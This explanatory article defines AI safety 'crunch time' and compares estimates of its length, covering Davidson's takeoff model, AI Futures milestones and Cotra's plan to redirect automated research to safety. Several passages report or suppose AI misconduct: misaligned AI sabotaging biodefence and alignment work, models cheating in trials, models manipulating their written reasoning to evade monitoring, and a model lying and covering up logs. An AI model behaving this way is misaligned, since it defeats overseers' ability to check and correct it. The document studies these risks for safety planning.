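# AI safety crunch time: how the critical period before transformative AI is defined and how long it may last

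## What "crunch time" means and what a definition has to specify

AI safety researchers use "crunch time" to mean a critical period shortly before AI becomes powerful enough to transform or endanger the world. They call such AI transformative, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers who use the phrase think that what companies, governments and researchers do in that period will matter more than what they do before it. They disagree about what starts and ends the period. Estimates of its length range from weeks to years, and some researchers doubt that it will stand out from the surrounding years at all.

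Anyone who plans safety work today has to guess how long the decisive period will last. Passing a law, training a researcher or building a secure data centre usually takes more than three months. Such tasks have a long lead time, which is the calendar time a task needs however much labour people put into it. If the period lasts only three months, they help only if someone finished them beforehand. If it lasts three years, a government could still legislate after the start, and a safety team could hire people, learn from the first very capable systems and drop the ideas that failed. A definition also has to specify which events start and end the period, because people who quote such figures often have different events in mind.

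### From decades to a few months

Early uses of the phrase covered a much longer period. In January 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, said in a video Q&A that it was crunch time for the human species. He compared it to the hour before a final exam, but said that hour might last a decade or thirty years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, titled the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "Crunch time". *Superintelligence 29*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, summarizes him as arguing that many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for better-equipped successors, while answers about AI safety are worth far more if they come early. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, saw no deadline. In an interview reproduced in the guide, he said he didn't work on evil AI for the same reason he didn't work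 on overpopulation on Mars.

The shorter meaning owes much to Eli Tyre (2021), in *How do we prepare for final crunch time*. Tyre used "crunch time" for the present century and "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years, when the essay assumes most of the work of aligning AI with human intentions will get done. Readers dropped the word "final", and Tyre later wished for a different name. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Slowing AI*, uses plain "crunch time" for the period "shortly before critical models are deployed". The shorter meaning still covers a wide range of lengths, and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, pointed out that a crunch time of one day would have little in common with one of five years.

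Meanwhile, the expected dates for transformative AI had moved closer. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who now writes the newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*, once thought the AI transition was most likely decades away. In early 2023 he concluded that he had to take seriously the possibility that it was years away.

### Start mark, end mark and unit

A definition of crunch time precise enough to plan with needs a start mark, an end mark and a unit for measuring the interval between them, called the window.

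Definitions differ widely on the event that ends crunch time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about how much time is left. Two are milestones of the technology: the first AI system with a particular ability, and the moment when AI does AI research without humans. Three are effects: a first impact on the physical world, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. The sixth is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this last date is the one to plan around. It may fall well before anyone sees AI in charge, so a plan that begins with the visible takeover could begin too late.

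Events used to mark the start of the window raise a different problem, because they may happen gradually and outsiders may not see them. Mowshowitz grants that self-improvement by AI will not begin at one fixed minute, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. It warns that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. If that happened, a company's staff and the general public would date the start of the same window differently.

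### What goes on inside the window

Several definitions rest on AI research automation, in which AI systems design, code, run and judge the experiments that improve AI. Toner and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up such research, and in that sense the leading companies had already begun automating research by the time of the workshop. Full automation, in which AI systems drive the entire process, is a far stronger condition. The work is divided roughly between research engineers, who write the code for experiments, watch for crashes and fix bugs, and research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power and interpret unexpected results.

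If AI does enough of both, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress that would previously have taken years happens in months. Participants in the Georgetown workshop broadly agreed that this could happen but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

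Takeoff is the more general term. It means the move from one specified level of AI capability to a higher one, and its speed is how long that takes. A takeoff can be slow, and it can stall. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates many possible takeoffs. In some runs, AI went from fully automating AI research to far exceeding human ability within months. In others, the intelligence explosion died out, and further progress had to wait for more computing power. A crunch-time window defined as ending at superintelligence could then last a very long time.

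Forecasters often track a takeoff in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains a new model with ten times the computation of its last one, and its algorithms have become four times as efficient, effective compute has grown fortyfold. With the old algorithms, the company would have needed forty times the computation to get an equally capable model. In most of the project's simulations, more than half of the progress comes from software, which a count of chips alone would miss.

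### The ladder of milestones

The same group defines a series of milestones. The lowest is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If all the programmers were away for a month, researchers could describe the experiments they wanted and get working code as fast as human programmers used to write it without AI.

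The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. This was AI that matched a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, with thirty copies of each, all working thirty times faster. The looser milestone comes earlier, so the same takeoff looks longer when measured from it.

The Superhuman AI Researcher comes next. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In addition to coding, it has research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. For example, if a company had a hundred promising ideas and enough chips to test five, the AI would pick the five, read the results and plan the next round. A senior scientist who overruled it would usually make matters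 worse.

Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks that people can do from a computer, including tasks outside AI research. Under the test in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, such an AI could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, though it might lack the computing power to automate them all at once.

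Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses "much better" to mean that in contract law, for example, a superintelligence would be twice as far above the best living lawyer as that lawyer is above the median one.

The ladder's two lower rungs concern only AI research, and the forecasters say their model's conversion of research skill into general skill is very rough. Any estimate of the time between the Superhuman AI Researcher and top-expert-dominating AI depends on that rough conversion.

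### One course of events, several windows

In one imagined course of AI progress, with invented dates, AI has changed enough office work by month 0 that governments and newspapers treat it as a leading issue. A company has an Automated Coder in month 24, a Superhuman AI Researcher in month 33 and top-expert-dominating AI in month 37. Humanity passes the point of no return in month 39 without noticing. Superintelligence follows in month 40, and the first large effects on factories and cities appear in month 46.

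| Start mark | End mark | Length of window |
|---|---|---|
| Society notices (month 0) | Large physical effects (month 46) | 46 months |
| Automated Coder (month 24) | Superintelligence (month 40) | 16 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (month 33) | Point of no return (month 39) | 6 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (month 33) | Top-expert-dominating AI (month 37) | 4 months |

Four observers could agree on every event in this story and still report lengths that differ more than elevenfold.

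Counting in work instead of months changes the figures again. For *AI 2027* the forecasters first estimated each gap in human-only time, the time the step would take if only the existing human staff did the research. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make progress at each milestone, and let the speed rise from one value to the next. Write W for the human-only time and s(t) for the speed of progress at time t, as a multiple of the human-only speed. The window then has the length T for which

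∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt = W.

If the four months in the last row of the table contain four years of human-only work, overall AI progress has averaged twelve times the human-only speed. Labour uplift, how many times faster AI makes researchers' work, has to be larger than that, because experiments also need chips, and speeding up researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips.

A planner needs both counts. If AI also speeds up safety research twelvefold, safety researchers get four years' worth of work done in the four months. If it speeds up their research only threefold, they get one year's worth done while AI capability advances by four years' worth. A parliament that needs eighteen months to pass a bill has four months in either case.

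### When the window opens and how long it stays open

In AI safety, "timelines" are forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, which is separate from how long the window lasts. For example, a company might build an Automated Coder in 2027 but lack the chips to test its AI's ideas, so that superintelligence takes another eight years. Another window could open in 2045 and close two months later. The early, long window leaves little time to prepare but plenty of time to react, and the late, short one does the reverse.

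Kokotajlo argues that a late start could mean a short crunch time, because the world will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then and a breakthrough could draw on all of it. In the group's own model, however, a late start tends to go with a slow takeoff. When one of its builders changed a setting so that the Automated Coder arrived only in January 2040, superintelligence followed in March 2044, more than four years later. A run with a more favourable setting had needed 2.7 years. The builder attributed the difference to computing power growing more slowly by the 2040s. Nobody has yet observed a takeoff that could show whether the stock of computing power or its growth rate matters more.

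Slower AI progress can both delay the start of crunch time and make it last longer. *AI 2027* placed the whole takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, within the year 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about a year and a half instead of one year.

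Forecasters therefore give the two quantities separately. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If both arrived in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

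Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The resulting lengths therefore assume that nobody tries to prolong the period.

### The positions in dispute

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-measurement organisation METR, described a window that opens when AI automates AI research and lasts about a year. A wider definition, which uses thresholds from Tom Davidson's takeoff model, runs from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them. That transition would take years, and society would notice it. Hadshar and Tyre define crunch time by human activity, as the time when important decisions or safety work are most concentrated. Yudkowsky and others expect a jump to superintelligence so sudden that it leaves no usable window. Gradualists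 expect AI to advance without such a jump, and some question whether there will be a distinct period at all.

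## The view that the window opens when AI automates AI research and lasts about a year

Ajeya Cotra set out this view in October 2025 in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. She was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. Her window opens once AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company, and perhaps at its competitors too. It closes when a superintelligence arrives that humans can't control and that could easily take over the world. She expects the window to last about twelve months if nobody intervenes.

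She treats the figure as rough. At other points in the conversation she mentioned six months, eighteen months, two years and even six years, and she didn't derive any of these from a model. She said that AI progress people would otherwise have expected over ten, twenty or thirty years might take a year or two, or only six months, which would be five to sixty times the old speed on average. A year later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar length by naively extrapolating from the acceleration at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

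### What counts as almost full automation

Cotra quantified "almost" in January 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She would count AI research as automated if the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff, leave the work to AI, and see its progress on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) slow by less than 25 percent. Day to day, she thought, researchers would name a broad goal, such as algorithms that learn from fewer examples, and thousands of AI agents would run the experiments. In her view, dismissing the staff at the time she wrote would have nearly halted progress. She gave automation in this sense a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Soon afterwards, she wrote there that her January forecasts for AI's software skills already looked much too conservative.

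In another post on Planned Obsolescence later that year, she divided the approach to automation into three stages. At adequacy, AI can make some progress without humans, however slowly. At parity, a company would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its human researchers, which is the Automated Coder's test applied to all of AI research. At supremacy, progress would speed up if the humans left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

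A hypothetical company might make 100 units of progress a month with humans and AI together, 60 with AI alone and 20 with humans alone. It has passed parity, because losing the AI would reduce its progress by 80 units and losing the humans by only 40. It still fails Cotra's 25 percent test, which requires AI alone to make more than 75 units.

Cotra guessed that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and that supremacy would follow within another year because a company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The period before supremacy would therefore last about three years if counted from adequacy, or one if counted from parity. Adequacy may pass unnoticed because no company will hand its research to AI that can barely do it, and Cotra said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had already been reached. Parity is also hard to detect,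 because no company will dismiss its researchers to find out how much they matter.

### Why the clock starts there

Wiblin asked why the timing should depend on the start of an intelligence explosion, since people should use AI for safety work as soon as it can help. Cotra partly agreed, saying that nobody should wait for crunch time before acting, but she had two reasons for singling out the period.

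A window of about a year favours work that pays off quickly. AI at this stage is also, by definition, good at AI research, so people can use it to improve the skills that AI still lacks. Suppose the best models write excellent code but give poor advice on stopping epidemics. Before the window opens, a biodefence group that wanted a better model would need scarce human specialists to gather the training data, adjust the model and build tools around it. Once the window opens, the group could leave most of that work to AI.

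If the window lasted five years, the argument based on its shortness would be much weaker. The argument based on AI research skill would still hold, and the start of the window would still be a good time to spend far more on AI labour.

### Redirecting AI labour

Cotra expects that companies will by default put nearly all the labour of their automated researchers into making AI better. She wants to move as much of it as possible to work that protects people from later generations of AI. The other protective work depends on alignment research, because it requires AI that is honest and does what people ask. AI could also find and patch security holes in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them, or speed up the detection of new pathogens. Cotra would also use it in negotiation, for example to look for policies that rival factions could all accept. Early systems would help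 people control and align the next generation, which would help with the one after that. The plan is compatible with pausing at the brink of an intelligence explosion, and people could work on it during the pause.

Cotra concedes that it sounds crazy to rely on the source of a danger to remove it, but she argues that people have done this before. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. This comparison is better evidence that the approach can work than that it can work within about a year. The police didn't have to be equipped within a year of the first car, and Cotra herself calls the AI window "especially narrow".

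The leading AI companies rely on something similar. OpenAI's plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026), states that the company will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". On the same day, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* for using automated research on alignment and for coordinating to slow down. None of the three documents states what share of AI labour would go to safety. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), the journalist Kahn described Pachocki's reasoning as circular, because the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

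Cotra thinks the lack of a quantitative commitment matters more than the plan's circularity. Wiblin suggested that the plan would most likely fail because alignment turned out to be incredibly hard, but she thinks the most likely failure is that companies never redirect their AI labour to safety. A company might have AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assign the equivalent of 100 to safety. That could be more safety staff than it ever had before, but only 0.1% of the total. She would like the safety share to rise steadily in the years beforehand, because a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead and large organisations are bad at abrupt changes of direction. No company had made a quantitative commitment, according to the interview summary, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026).

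An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of where computing power goes when nobody has assigned it in advance. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons. OpenAI found that over the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but researchers offset about 85 percent of that drop by allocating more to other models. The restriction wasn't meant to move computing power to safety work, so it didn't test Cotra's plan. It does suggest that limiting one use of computing power isn't enough to make researchers redirect it to safety.

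Governments could require companies to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety research, but Cotra doubts that they could enforce this. Inspectors would have to decide which projects count as safety research, and she thinks regulators lack the technical expertise. Wiblin suggested a contract under which all the companies would spend, say, half their computing power on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected antitrust law to be an obstacle. Some of the pressure for coordination now comes from inside the companies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

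Outsiders could also buy AI labour. Cotra and Wiblin discussed whether Open Philanthropy should hold billions of dollars ready for the start of crunch time and then spend them very fast on computing power for protective work. Cotra worried that the leading company might keep its best model to itself, or charge an extremely high price because every chip it rents out is a chip it can't use to build the next model. A funder can hedge against high prices by owning chips or shares in chip makers, but it has no comparable hedge against a refusal to sell. Cotra guessed that the leading companies would be within about a month of each other when the window opened, and that competition would force them to keep selling. But if AI progress speeds up further progress, a small lead grows, and she was very unsure what the companies would do later in the window.

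### The conditions, and the cases that break them

Cotra's plan needs a period in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. People must be able to notice the period approaching, and it must last at least six months to a year without any special slowdown. If AI instead crossed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days or weeks, she says, the plan wouldn't work, and people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

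A window can also be long enough and visible enough but still useless for protective work. Cotra imagines AI that excels at AI research and is good at nothing else, much as the program AlphaFold excels at predicting the shapes of proteins. Everyone can see that research is accelerating and that six months remain, then three, but nobody can get the AI to help with protection. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be dangerous either. Cotra answered that it could still stumble on a training method that produces a highly general superintelligence, and the danger would then arrive at the very end of the window.

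Experiments in 2026 count against the extreme form of this case. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The copies had a forum for sharing results and a server that scored their ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they recovered 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those the company sells.

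In August Anthropic reported a broader trial, in which Claude worked on ten alignment failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it, checked the scores and started again. On deception it closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and its best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen. Six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent, though they had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This is close to the relay between generations that Cotra has in mind. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap within 60 hours, while the released model reached 72 percent after the company's full alignment training.

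All of these tasks came with a score, and AI is strongest on tasks of that kind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that AI could complete, about half the time, software jobs that would take a person years, provided the results were easy to check and the job needed few new ideas. Cotra expects AI to do worse the further a task is from software and machine learning, and she named moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design as likely weak spots. Her remedy is to use automated AI research to broaden AI's skills, a prospect that partly led her to start the window when that research is automated. But a company that wants to train AI in moral philosophy needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and having more AI researchers doesn't obviously provide one. The narrow-AI case therefore looks weak for much of alignment research but remains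 open for the social and political half of her list.

Wiblin raised a related worry, that AI might learn to do harm before it learns to prevent it. For example, a company might build a model that can design viruses before anyone has one that understands medicine and society well enough to plan a defence. Cotra accepted this. She treats AI's help with defence as a forecast that people should plan around, and thinks that in many cases they should specialise now in what AI will find hardest. Even AI that can plan a defence may be unable to carry it out. A company can easily train AI to write good white papers because a reader can judge one in an afternoon. Training AI to run a factory is harder because it takes months to tell whether the AI is doing it well. Computer security already shows a mild form of the problem. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand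 serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of a project, and defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as AI finds them.

The remaining case is misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, that does the protective work badly on purpose. Wiblin suggested that this would mainly spoil alignment research and leave the other items on the list intact. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to sabotage biodefence. It would also have a reason to give bad help to anyone trying to make human institutions think more clearly, because those institutions might then catch it.

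People would then have to check what the AI produced, which takes up part of the window. Suppose a piece of safety research used to take a person eight hours, and AI now does it in one but a person needs four more to verify it. The total falls from eight hours to five. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below four, so safety research would never go more than twice as fast, while unchecked capability research kept accelerating. If people skip the checks, Cotra says, they "hand the AIs the power to take over". She is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which are ways of getting useful work out of AI that people don't trust, will be enough for the early systems.

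The evidence on that point is mixed. Anthropic had one model read about 1,600 transcripts from its August trial, and the model found attempts to cheat in 39. The company thinks it caught most of the cheating, because intentions to cheat still tended to appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI's Pachocki reports that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. Cotra says that if control failed and the AI would help only with AI research, even a long slowdown would leave people to solve the problems on their own.

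Some work is hard to speed up even when the AI is trustworthy. A deep theoretical problem may need three or four insights in sequence, and a hundred AI systems working in parallel can't look for the second until one of them has found the first. An agreement between the United States and China probably still needs officials from both countries to meet and ratify it. So six months, the least that Cotra asks for, might be plenty of time to patch software but far too little to conclude a treaty.

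### How anyone would know

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but Cotra doesn't think they would lead anyone to raise the alarm. Scores on a new test rise slowly, then fast, then flatten near the top. Researchers then write a harder test, and the pattern repeats. A perfect score on every test that existed in late 2025 wouldn't have convinced her that an AI could take over the world. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. She pointed to a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. She didn't expect that result to last, but it showed how much test scores can overstate an AI's usefulness at work.

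Companies also tend to publish scores when they release a product, but the risk she has in mind could come from a model that is never released. She proposes that they report their best internal scores every three months. Even then, outsiders could miss the first three months of a twelve-month window.

Cotra would rather know how much companies let AI do unsupervised. She proposes measuring the share of a company's code changes that AI has mostly written and mostly reviewed. As long as people approve every change, their reading speed limits the pace of work, so a rising share would show that this limit was easing and that the company trusted its AI more. For the same reason, she wants to track how many higher-level decisions companies leave to AI. She also asks for the results of internal productivity experiments, staff estimates of their own speed-up, and the worst cases of misbehaviour,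 such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs. The clearest signal is a company noticing that it is making discoveries faster than before, but Cotra calls this a very late signal because the acceleration is already under way by then.

She wants most of this data to be public, because a government office with ten or even fifty people working on the subject would struggle to interpret it in time and to get anyone to act on it. Rumours in San Francisco don't persuade officials in Washington or Brussels. She thinks it would help far more if a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, looked at the figures and changed his mind. However, companies have reasons to keep the figures private, since a high rate of discovery encourages rivals to copy them and a low one puts off investors.

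Since the interview, companies have published part of what Cotra asked for. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and an automated reviewer was reading proposed changes. This information covered writing and review separately but did not show how often code was both written and reviewed without people. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its AI agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By Cotra's standard, these last two findings mean that OpenAI's research still depended on its staff.

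Outside investigators can see more, but they can't always publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the investigators state their main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

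## The view that the window opens when society notices and lasts for years

In early 2025, a forecaster on the discussion site LessWrong proposed a wider definition, in which crunch time starts when investors and governments realise what AI is about to be worth and ends when AI can do all the work in the economy. This window opens earlier than Cotra's, which opens when research inside an AI company hardly needs people. The definition appeared in an update to an older takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson. With the update's settings, the window lasts two to three years. The forecaster expected many good policies to become possible in that time.

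Davidson calls the opening event "wake-up". It occurs when many important actors see that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year and begin to raise their investment as fast as they can. In the simulation, Davidson assumes this happens when AI can automate 6 percent of all economic tasks. The forecaster also started crunch time at wake-up, but equated it with AI that can automate 20 percent of the tasks in AI research. AI research reaches 20 percent before the economy as a whole because it is easier for AI than most other work.

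Davidson's estimate of the period's length depends on which tasks are counted. In his main estimate, the median time for AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the whole economy to 100 percent is three years. For AI research tasks, the median is five years.

Davidson counts a task as automated once a company could profitably hand it to AI within a year, if it made the change a priority. AI can therefore pass the 20 percent mark while people still do nearly all of the work. He weights each task by what it was worth in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half went to workers, so AI that could do 20 percent of their work could add about $10 trillion a year.

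### Davidson's model of 2023

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* traces this kind of forecast back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain, in operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and gave a median date of 2050. Davidson kept her method for estimating the computation required, and added the help that AI gives to AI research before that level is reached.

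Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute a company needs to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

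The evidence for that guess is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times more computation to train its language model GPT-3 than to train GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap. Together they would multiply training computation by 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude. He got a smaller estimate from brain sizes. In the data he used, a person with a 10 percent larger brain scores about five IQ points higher. If that relation held for much larger brains, which he called a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times the size would add about 120 points. He judged this enough to cross the gap, and equated it to roughly two orders of magnitude more training computation.

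In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objected to this second kind of evidence. The gap stretches from the useful task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest. Comparisons between brains, or between good and bad players of one game, are weak evidence about that range, because AI has passed the best humans in some fields and barely started in others. The reviewer would treat most of these figures as lower bounds and use the largest, whereas Davidson seemed to average them. Using the largest would make the gap wider and the window longer. Even so, the reviewer thought there was a good chance of a takeoff much faster than Davidson's, because some new trick in prompting or design that the model can't represent might enable AI to do the full range of tasks within the decade.

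The speed depends on how fast the product of three quantities grows: the efficiency of the algorithms, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson first estimated this growth by assuming that people invested more and more in AI but never used it to do any work. A simple calculation gave half an order of magnitude a year, at which rate the crossing would take eight years. The full model, which includes more of the obstacles to investment, gave about twelve years. When he let AI take over part of the research as it improved, the estimate fell to about five years.

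He modeled this help with a formula from the economics of automation. Suppose AI does a fraction x of the research tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI is also cheap to copy, so a company can do far more of the automated tasks, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. Under Davidson's guess about how strongly they do so, output is multiplied by at most 1/(1 − x)³.

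At 20 percent automation, research goes 1.25 to about 2 times as fast. At 50 percent it goes 2 to 8 times as fast, and at 75 percent, 4 to 64 times. Most of the acceleration comes near the end of the transition. These immediate gains shrink over time as the easier discoveries run out.

Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for its uncertain inputs. He redrew any values that implied AI was already doing more of the world's work in 2023 than anyone could see. This ruled out many of the widest gaps and lowered the median crossing to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work lowered it to about three. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years. After he allowed for what the model leaves out, his own estimate was also three years, with a 10 percent chance of more than twenty.

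### What the update changed

By early 2025 two of Davidson's inputs looked badly out of date. The first was the growth rate of effective compute, which he had originally set at about 2.5-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI had since found that developers were using four to five times as much computation in training each year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. Combined, that is roughly twelvefold growth a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) later gave a slightly higher estimate for the algorithmic part, about 3.5-fold a year.

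The second change was to the estimate of how much compute full automation would require. Davidson's median guess was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. The forecaster worked forward from existing models instead. The best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, and the forecaster judged that they could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent to 20 percent of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 percent to 100 percent takes another four. Starting from 2.5 percent, full automation would therefore take a little over five more orders of magnitude, or about 2 × 10³² operations in total, which is some 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure.

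The 2.5 percent estimate has the weakest support of any number in the update. The forecaster supported it with two sources. In tests by METR, late-2024 models scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts who had four hours. In interviews, researchers expected coding to be automated first. Neither source measured a share of tasks, so the forecaster gave a range of 1 to 10 percent and also checked whether an AI that did 2.5 percent of a researcher's work would be worth what researchers would plausibly pay for it.

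The original model predicted full automation in about 2040. Using the new growth figures moved that date to late 2034, lowering the threshold for full automation moved it to 2032, and making both changes moved it to late 2028. The forecaster then built three scenarios around these settings, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035, and gave 2030 as the mean.

### From the gap to a length in years

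A reader can reproduce the length of the window by hand. If the gap is a factor G and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the crossing takes

T = log₁₀ G / log₁₀ g years.

A gap of 10,000 is 4 orders of magnitude, and twelvefold yearly growth covers 1.08 of them a year, so the length is 3.7 years. With the original 2.5-fold growth, it is ten years. The forecaster called the new growth five times faster, comparing the yearly factors of 12 and 2.5. But the length depends on orders of magnitude per year, and by that measure growth is 2.7 times faster.

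| Effective-compute gap | 2.5-fold growth a year | 5.6-fold | 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 10,000-fold | 10 years | 5.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 100,000,000-fold | 20 years | 11 years | 7.4 years |

The middle column uses the slower growth rates that the update's central scenario reaches by the early 2030s, as training runs become too expensive to keep scaling up at the old pace. The rows cover Davidson's range for the gap and differ by a factor of eight. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters much less. If progress is 3.5-fold instead of threefold, the 3.7 years become 3.5.

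None of these figures includes help from AI. Davidson's simulation does, and when the forecaster ran it with the new settings, the window was two to three years, so this feedback removes about a year or a little more. The original settings gave four years. The new settings shorten the simulated window less than they shorten the one calculated by hand, because rising investment and AI's help had already removed most of the ten years. *GATE* (2025), a later model of automation from Epoch AI, adds a cost for expanding chips and other capital quickly, and newer models treat the feedback from software in more detail.

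Two to three years may be somewhat too long for these settings, because the update lowered the finishing line but kept the gap at four orders of magnitude. Davidson had argued that a lower finishing line makes a wide gap less likely, since there is less room below it. When he reran his model with a median finishing line of about 10³¹, the median crossing fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 for the economy, and from 4.3 to 3.7 for AI research.

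Progress inside the window is very uneven. In the central scenario, AI can do at least 10 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20 percent by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. For most of that time, people still do most of the work and AI progress hardly speeds up. Once AI does more than 80 percent of the research, progress runs five to ten times faster than ever before for one to two years. Effective compute grows by about five orders of magnitude in the six years before 2028, and by about ten in the two years around full automation. Roughly three-quarters of the growth in those two years comes in the year after full automation, when this window has already closed.

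The long window and Cotra's short one can therefore both occur in the same scenario, because hers opens close to when the long one ends and covers the faster AI progress that follows. A government that counts on two to three years after society notices gets most of that time with AI progressing at roughly the familiar pace. If it is still drafting its law when AI automates the last fifth of research, the systems the law describes may be obsolete before the vote.

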